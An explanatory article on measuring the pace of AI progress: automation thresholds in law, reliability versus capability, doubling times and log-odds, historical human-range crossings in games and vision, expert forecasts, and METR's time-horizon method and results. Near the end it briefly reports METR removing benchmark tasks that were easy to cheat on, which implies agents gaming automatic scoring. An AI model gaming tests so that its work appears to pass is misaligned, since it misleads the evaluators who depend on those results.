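# Whether AI progress is exponential, and how quickly tasks become automatable in different fields

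## What it means for a task to become automatable

A task is automatable when a machine can do it well enough that no person has to correct the result. For most of the history of computing, this was true only of work that a programmer could write out as rules, such as payroll or stock-keeping. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write text and computer code, have extended it to drafting, analysis and programming, and their developers release better models every few months. Many people who follow the field call this progress exponential, and much planning about jobs, research and regulation now relies on that description. "Exponential" has an exact meaning that only some measures of AI can satisfy. "Automatable" has to be defined first, because the date a task became automatable can shift by years depending on the definition.

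### The automation threshold

An automation threshold is a stated success rate and level of quality at which an AI system can do a given task without human correction. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked US workers to grade AI answers to written tasks from their own occupations, and collected more than 60,000 grades for 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as just sufficient, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that. The models earned at least a 7 in 60% of cases, at least an 8 in 49.7%, and a 9 in 27%. Whether AI can be said to do most of these tasks or only about a quarter of them therefore depends on the quality required.

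A non-disclosure agreement is a standard contract in which two companies promise to keep each other's information secret. The earliest date anyone could give for its automation is probably 7 November 2023, when Luminance (2023), a British legal software company, announced that its system had negotiated a contract between two parties without human intervention. Legal Dive, a trade publication, described the same demonstration as the negotiation of a non-disclosure agreement with no lawyers involved "except for sign-off". The demonstration covered one contract, chosen by the vendor, and the two accounts differ on whether a person checked it.

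Whether legal drafting counts as automatable depends on how often the drafts must be reliable. In September 2025, LawNext (2025) reported a LegalBenchmarks.ai study that gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to company lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the best lawyer did so 70% of the time. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, only one draft more than the best lawyer. By the standard of an experienced lawyer's first draft, the task was therefore automatable by then, but no tool or lawyer had reached 90%.

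Quality standards in law can also be much stricter than an average score. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) rated nearly 9,000 AI-drafted contract clauses on nine dimensions, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void or dangerous), and used each clause's worst rating as its overall score. A clause with eight 1s and one 4 averages 1.3 but scores a 4 under this rule, because one unlawful term can make the whole clause unusable. Only 23.9% of the clauses were rated ready to use, and 40.7% were rated either ready to use or "generally safe", the next grade. The study tested four small, cheap models, so its results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

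Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has a test for the best systems. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes how an agent (a model that works through a job in steps, using software tools) receives a client's files and a short instruction and must hand in finished work. Lawyers have broken each job into pass-or-fail criteria, 57 of them for a review of contracts before a company sale, and the job counts as done only if the work meets every one. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the price of the deal.

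In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run of Harvey's test updated on 19 November 2026, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the jobs, since completing a job requires meeting all its criteria. Most of the gap comes from the number of criteria per job, which is about 60 in Harvey's public tasks. A model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 60 in about 10% of jobs (0.963⁶⁰). The actual figure is higher, probably because the misses cluster in the same jobs. If the criteria were independent, a model would need a 98.9% chance of meeting each one to complete half the jobs.

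Who checks the result also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, another run of Harvey's test, compares the finished work with the client's files and gives a job zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, compared with 94.4% for the top-ranked system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2. But Muse Spark averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per job, compared with Astra's 0.03, and its final score was 8.9%, compared with Astra's 20.8%. A checker who used only the criteria and never opened the files would have preferred the worse work. The checkers in both runs were AI models, so all of these figures are somewhat uncertain.

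### Capability, reliability and adoption

People who say that AI "can now do" a task may mean that a system has shown it can do the task, that a system does it reliably, or that employers have stopped giving it to people. These can happen years apart.

Most tests measure capability, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds. This average doesn't show reliability, which is how consistently the system performs from one attempt to the next. Suppose two systems both score 50% on ten tasks. One always succeeds on the same five and always fails on the others, while the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task. An employer could let the first system do its five tasks unchecked, but would have to check everything the second one did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times, taking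 its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, which yields 1 for the first system and 0 for the second. Real models fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, reports that on software tasks of roughly two hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

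Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They also checked how well the models handled reworded instructions and whether their stated confidence matched their results. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on a simulated customer-service desk and hardly at all on a test of general assistant work. Some parts of reliability did improve, including the match between confidence and results. The study used only two tests, with one software set-up for each, so it is good evidence that reliability does not automatically improve with capability, but weaker evidence about how fast it improves on other tasks.

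A task requires less reliability from AI when a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable without supervision. LawNext reported that, of 72 lawyers who already used AI, 55% were comfortable with accuracy below 90% and only 6% insisted on 100%. They could tolerate errors because they read the drafts anyway. Asked what would make them use AI more, 35% chose easier checking and 21% chose better accuracy. On the scale used by Mertens and colleagues, this kind of assistance rates 4 to 6, "useful with edits", which is below any automation threshold.

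Adoption is the employer's decision to hand the task over. It can lag far behind capability because of obstacles that capability tests don't measure. Mertens and colleagues put all the information that a task required into the prompt, but in an office somebody has to gather it, connect the systems, satisfy the regulator and find that the saving covers the cost. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports full rollout at 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers, but this figure counts firms using the tools, and their lawyers may still review every page. Adoption can also come too early, as when New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that gave them illegal advice.

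### Exponential growth

In everyday speech "exponential" means fast. In mathematics a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the factor may be small: savings at 2% interest grow exponentially. The usual way to state the speed is the doubling time, the calendar time in which the quantity doubles. With a starting value N₀ and a doubling time d, the value after time t is

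N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

A doubling time of 4 months fits three doublings into a year, so the quantity grows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times. A doubling time of 7 months gives 2^(12/7), about 3.3 times. The difference looks modest at first and becomes enormous. Suppose the longest task a system can handle takes a person one hour today:

| Growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
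| Doubles every 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 35 hours |
| Adds 7 hours a year | 8 hours | 15 hours | 22 hours |

The top and bottom rows agree after one year, so someone with only today's and next year's measurements could not tell exponential growth from steady addition. This is one reason short records are such weak evidence of which kind of growth is occurring.

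On an ordinary chart an exponential is a curve that seems to lie flat and then shoot up, and the point where it "takes off" depends on how the chart is drawn. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion. It gives equal ratios equal distances, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. Steady exponential growth is therefore straight on such a chart, a line that bends upward means that the doubling time is getting shorter, and one that bends downward means that it is getting longer.

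### Why a percentage score cannot keep doubling

Only a quantity without a ceiling can keep growing exponentially. Task length has no ceiling, and METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is based on it. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. A percentage score, by contrast, has to level off as it nears 100, however fast the technology improves. A score of 20% can double to 40% and again to 80%, but it can't double again.

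Statisticians handle this by changing the unit. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep doubling forever. Converting log-odds x to a success rate p gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is S-shaped. It is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

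If, for illustration, an AI system's odds of succeeding at a task doubled every year, a success rate of 10% would rise to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78%, 88% and 93% in the following years. The yearly gain would climb from 8 points to 17, then fall to 6. Someone watching only the success rate would see a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau, even though the odds doubled every year. Mertens and colleagues assume this pattern in their model of AI progress, in which each step forward in release date multiplies the odds by a constant factor, so progress is exponential in the odds and S-shaped in the success rate.

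The same arithmetic shows how much the date depends on the success rate required. At that invented rate, a system that succeeds half the time today reaches 80% in two years, 90% in a little over three, and 99% in more than six and a half. The logistic curve is a convenient choice that nobody has shown to be a law, and near 0 or 100% another curve could fit the same data but give different dates. Mertens and colleagues tried one alternative and their projections barely changed, which offers limited reassurance.

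### Tests, saturation and verifiable tasks

Nearly everything known about the pace of AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. Only the results of frontier models, those among the most capable when released, matter for measuring pace, because a weak new model doesn't show what has become possible.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers then write a harder one. The Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can join the scores on the old and new tests into a single line. In 2013, a careful reader might have used speech-recognition scores to guess those of 2015, but could not have used them to predict that reading-comprehension scores would start to climb after 2016. Saturation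 also does not prove that the matching job is automatable. By 2018, language models had passed the human score on a reading test but were still useless for most tasks. Faulty tests can also hold scores down. In the customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so a system that did everything right could be marked wrong.

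Good tests are also easier to find in some fields than in others. A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked quickly and automatically, such as code that must pass a set of tests. METR's tasks are verifiable and come mostly from software, machine learning and computer security. Contract work can't be checked this way, so Harvey needed lawyers to write more than 75,000 criteria and AI judges to apply them. Verifiability can also speed up progress, because a quick automatic check can be used to train a model as well as grade it. Grupen and colleagues mention that their pass-or-fail criteria can serve as rewards in training. Software therefore has the best measurements, and there is also reason to expect fast progress there, so a trend measured in software may not hold for contracts or nursing notes.

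Two questions remain. The first is whether progress has been exponential on some measure with no upper limit, and whether individual tasks go from failure to success quickly or gradually. The second is how fast progress is in each field, and whether the doubling time in one field helps predict the doubling time in another.

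## The record of human-level performance, from chess to 2026

Board games have the longest record of AI progress, because programmers began writing game-playing programs in the early 1950s and the result of a game shows who played better. Machines overtook the best human players of Othello around 1997, Scrabble in 2006, and both shogi (Japanese chess) and two-player no-limit poker in 2017. Judging the pace of progress in each game also requires knowing when that progress began.

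Machines spent about four decades beating better and better chess players before one beat the world champion, according to *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts offers this history as a counterexample to the common argument that a machine as able as an ordinary person would soon be as able as Einstein, because an ordinary person's brain is so similar to his.

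### From beginner to best human

AI Impacts tried to find the year a machine first matched a beginner and the year one matched the best human. For some tasks it had to use other end points.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
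| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Image recognition | Untrained volunteer, 2012 | One trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |
| Diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |

Chess has the most useful scale. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and a lead of D points gives the stronger player an expected score per game of

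1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. This is the logistic curve again in another unit. Every 400 points multiply the odds by 10, and every 120 points double them. A rating has no ceiling, so it can also show what happened after machines had passed people.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) defines the human range as 800 points, a typical beginner's rating, to 2882, the rating Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The date when machines entered this range is uncertain because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who rated a 1957 machine at about 800 points and apparently gave no source. The end date depends on the measure used. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating, so AI Impacts used 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the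 highest human rating was 2851. Deep Blue was a supercomputer, but by 2006 a personal computer could play at a comparable level, and by about 2009 a phone could too.

Going by these dates, machines gained 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year, which doubled their odds against a fixed opponent every 2.8 years. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. Machines therefore improved about as fast after passing the best human as they had before. Three data points can't show whether progress was steady between them, and the first is the least reliable.

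The evidence for draughts is thinner, and AI Impacts calls its own data somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates beginner-level play to this demonstration, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw the program. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with cancer. Chinook took the title without having beaten him in the match. The result of perfect play is known for draughts, unlike chess, because in 2007 a Canadian team worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position.

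Go programs date from 1968 and had probably passed human beginners by 1987. In May 2017, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are little evidence of who is stronger, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, gives another reason to think that programs reached the top human level that year. In October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Even if the May version would win only 11 games in 100 against Ke Jie, the new one should win about half, because odds multiply under the Elo formula (89/11 × 11/89 = 1, or even odds).

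StarCraft is a video game, released in 1998, in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its view that a program could beat a novice from the start on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. In December 2018, 20 years after the game's release, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. That player seems to have ranked 13th in that year's main competition, so the 20 years do not include the time needed to beat the best human. The comparison also depends on how quickly the program may give commands, since acting faster than any human hand is an advantage that has little to do with strategy.

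The shortest span comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program gets a picture right if the correct label is among its five guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates the bottom of the human range from a test of five people, the researchers and a few of their friends. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The top of the range is 94.9%, scored by a single annotator who had practised the categories. AlexNet, a neural network, passed the volunteers' median in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network passed the annotator in 2015 with 95.5%.

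Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, had the opposite history. Automatic systems started close to expert level at diagnosing it from images but took two decades to close the small gap. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson reports that specialists averaged 82% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they flag) and 95% specificity (the share of healthy eyes they clear). The first automatic system, in 1996, reached 88.4% and 83.5%, but no system matched specialists on both measures until Google's in late 2016. Johnson puts the wait at about ten years, although the dates given are twenty years apart. The systems in between used different sets of images, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

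### Why the spans differ

Machines took 49 years to cross the human range in chess and 3 years on ImageNet, mostly because the range is wider in chess. The odds of winning double about 17 times between a beginner at 800 points and Carlsen at 2882, while the odds of labelling a photograph correctly double about twice between the median volunteer and the trained annotator. Machines doubled their odds every 2.8 years in chess and every 1.5 years on ImageNet, so the pace differed by a factor of about two, while the total time differed by a factor of 16. The comparison is rough because these odds measure different things.

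The time from beginner to best human also depends on how much practice the beginner has had. An untrained volunteer on ImageNet has spent a lifetime looking at things, whereas a chess beginner has hardly practised. Machines seem to have played chess at beginner level almost as soon as they could play a complete game. In image recognition, AI Impacts counts at least 14 years from an early success in 1998 to the volunteers' level. Measuring from the first working system to the best human gives about 17 years for images instead of 3, but still about 49 for chess.

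For many tasks, nobody can date when AI entered the range of human performance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports a largely abandoned attempt to measure how long AI took to cross that range in several fields. The attempt failed partly because researchers had compared some systems only with experts. The record therefore leans towards games, where people of every level play and scores are kept. It is good evidence that AI can take decades to cross the human range, but it doesn't reliably predict how long the next task will take.

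### Whether the intervals are shrinking

In the table of six tasks, every climb that began after 1990 was shorter than every climb that began before. The list would probably show this pattern even if progress had not sped up, because it leaves out unfinished climbs. AI Impacts compiled most of it in 2020, so a climb that began in 1998 could appear only if it took 22 years or less.

Tests written for language models have a related bias. Researchers design each new test to be just beyond what the best models can do. A test makes news when models master it, while one on which scores barely move attracts less attention. How long a test lasts also depends on the score at which models start. Suppose a model's odds of success double every year. It will take eight and a half years to reach 95% on a test where it starts at 5%, and just over six on a test where it starts at 20%. Newer tests could therefore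 last less time than older ones simply because researchers made them easier.

Leaked test questions and faulty answer keys also distort the dates. If a test's problems and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory, which makes the recorded date too early. Faulty answer keys have the opposite effect. In his essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam adds that tests a machine can mark as right or wrong leave out much of the messiness of real work, even in computer science.

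Measuring how long the odds of success took to double while a test was in use avoids some of these problems, because it ignores when the test began and ended. The newest figures suitable for this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates the share of the company's own research tasks that its coding agents complete without help. The last column is calculated from the scores.

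| Task | Period | First score | Last score | Odds doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, up to the best human | 1957–2006 | 800 points | 2902 points | 2.8 years |
| Chess, beyond the best human | 2006–2020 | 2902 points | 3558 points | 2.6 years |
| ImageNet | 2010–2012 | 71.8% | 84.7% | 1.8 years |
| ImageNet | 2012–2015 | 84.7% | 95.5% | 1.5 years |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | March–October 2026 | 23% | 46% | 4.6 months |
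| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | March–October 2026 | 13% | 35% | 3.8 months |

By this measure the pace has risen a great deal. A generous starting score can't explain the rise, but other things might. OpenAI's figures cover only seven months and are the company's own estimates, and its researchers may have given the agents different work in October than in March. The tasks are also mostly in computing, where fast progress is most likely. Chess programs ran for decades on slow machines that few people were trying to improve. The table makes shrinking intervals plausible for software and AI research, but its figures shouldn't be applied to other work.

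Outside evidence is consistent with this but hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the report and concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it.

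### Expert forecasts and what happened

AI Impacts has run the largest and longest-running survey of AI researchers four times, so their forecasts can be used to check whether they foresaw any speed-up in progress. The main question is when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest round, gives the dates.

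| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. These researchers moved theirs earlier three times in a row, by 2, 12 and 5 years. That would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that they had been underestimating the pace of progress.

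Small shifts in the forecast date may also come from the method. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, which takes several judgement calls. For the 2022 survey, Grace (2022) gave a date of 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, while the later journal paper by Korzekwa and co-authors implies 2060.

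The wording of the question matters far more. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and the even-chance date was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years later than the date for every task, even though an occupation would seem to consist of tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. Neither date is a precise estimate of when work will become automatable.

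AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024 and appeared about 21 months later.

Narrower milestones are more useful, since some of them can be checked within a few years. In 2023 AI Impacts asked experts when 39 tasks would become feasible, and received around 250 estimates for each. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to, which is much easier to meet than a threshold for automation. For most of the 32 tasks that had also been in the 2022 survey, the expected date had moved earlier. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*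 reports that the expected wait for AI-written bestselling fiction had fallen by more than half, which put the date at about 2030, and that the expected date for automating an AI researcher's job had moved 25 years earlier.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the 2023 survey, reports at least an even chance that AI will reach several milestones by 2028. They include building a payment website from scratch, writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new work, and downloading a language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use) without help. OpenAI reports that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run and 79% of those that involved monitoring one. A laboratory with such agents could probably build, within a year, a system that fine-tunes a model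 unaided, so the fine-tuning milestone has probably arrived early by the survey's definition, though not by an automation threshold of 80%.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked both groups to forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters for the end of 2026. Both imply a doubling time of about 7 months, and at that pace the horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Either the experts expected growth to slow sharply after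 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

A median also doesn't show how widely forecasters disagree. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises on his blog an earlier round in which panellists forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter expected 50%, and the least optimistic quarter 10%. He also repeats a claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a fast scenario by 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute has since reworded. An update to its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the question asked what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that the fast scenario fitted best. The average answer of 23% is therefore a forecast of other people's opinions, not a probability that the scenario will happen.

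*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes predictions for the year that its author made in mid-January. By early March, the one for the 50% time horizon on software tasks was clearly too low. Another was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that this prediction had failed too, but then looked more closely and found the case ambiguous.

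Other forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Naam finds that, in OpenAI's internal results, the length of task that agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates steeply. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the heads of the leading AI companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. 2026 is nearly over, and OpenAI reports that people are still central to its own research. In 2023, experts expected the job of an AI researcher to become automatable decades sooner than they had a year before, but people still do that job, with AI's help.

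## How the length of task that AI can complete is measured

METR's time horizon measures AI programming ability on a scale with no upper limit, like the Elo rating in chess. To calculate it for models released since 2019, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested them on software tasks ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

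### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a computer program can mark. Of these, 66 are single steps in a software developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer). Another 97, mainly from the HCAST collection, take between 1 minute and 30 hours. One of them is to repair a faulty input file for a molecular simulation, which takes 9 minutes. Another is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another and write a program that does it, which takes 56 minutes. The last seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

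A long task has to be one piece of work. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR then hired professionals in software, machine learning and computer security and timed them doing the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the models. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of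 two hours. A single very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves out the failed attempts when it sets a task's length. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the recorded lengths are too short. METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

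In the 2025 study, each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the model must reach the target that METR set for people. On the eight-hour research problems, it must instead reach the average score that people achieved in seven to nine hours.

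The next step is to fit a success curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, h the model's time horizon and β the slope, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β. Kwa and colleagues chose the values of h and β that best match the record of successes and failures. Many tasks are variants of one another, so they gave each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 variants therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, not 16 times.

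The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate as h × 2^(−L/β), where L is the log-odds of that rate (1.39 for 80%).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, can serve as an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.39 over those 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. With h and β known, the formula gives the model's predicted success at every other length:

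| Task length | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.92 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.30 | 43% |
| 16 hours | −0.70 | 33% |

This model can therefore still fail at shorter tasks, despite its horizon of nearly five hours. According to this curve, it fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes a third of the tasks that take a person two working days. The gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was unusually wide; Kwa and colleagues had found 50% horizons only four to six times as long as 80% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

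### From time horizons to a doubling time

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

Comparing the first and last models in the series gives a rough check of the doubling time. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and its o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, which is one every 6.3 months. The fitted line gives a slightly slower pace because it uses every model, and o3 was well above the line.

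Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how much the result depended on the particular tasks. They drew task families at random from their collection, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and recalculated the doubling time. Across 10,000 repetitions, 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days.

The interval for a single model is much wider than this, but most of the error is common to all the models. A collection that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the pace of growth than about any one model's horizon. Similarly, if every task took people half as long as recorded, every horizon would also be half as long, but the doubling time would not change.

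### The results so far

METR replaced its original collection of tasks in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The figures below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's announcement of the new collection, and the one for GPT-2 comes from the original study. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from a newer set of tasks.

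| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
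| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting in the curve fit that limits extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high. A 20% error equals about six weeks of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023, so it matters much less than the width of the intervals.

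Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The trend line became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but three models that it tested on the new tasks in both systems had nearly the same horizons in each.

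The last column of this table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

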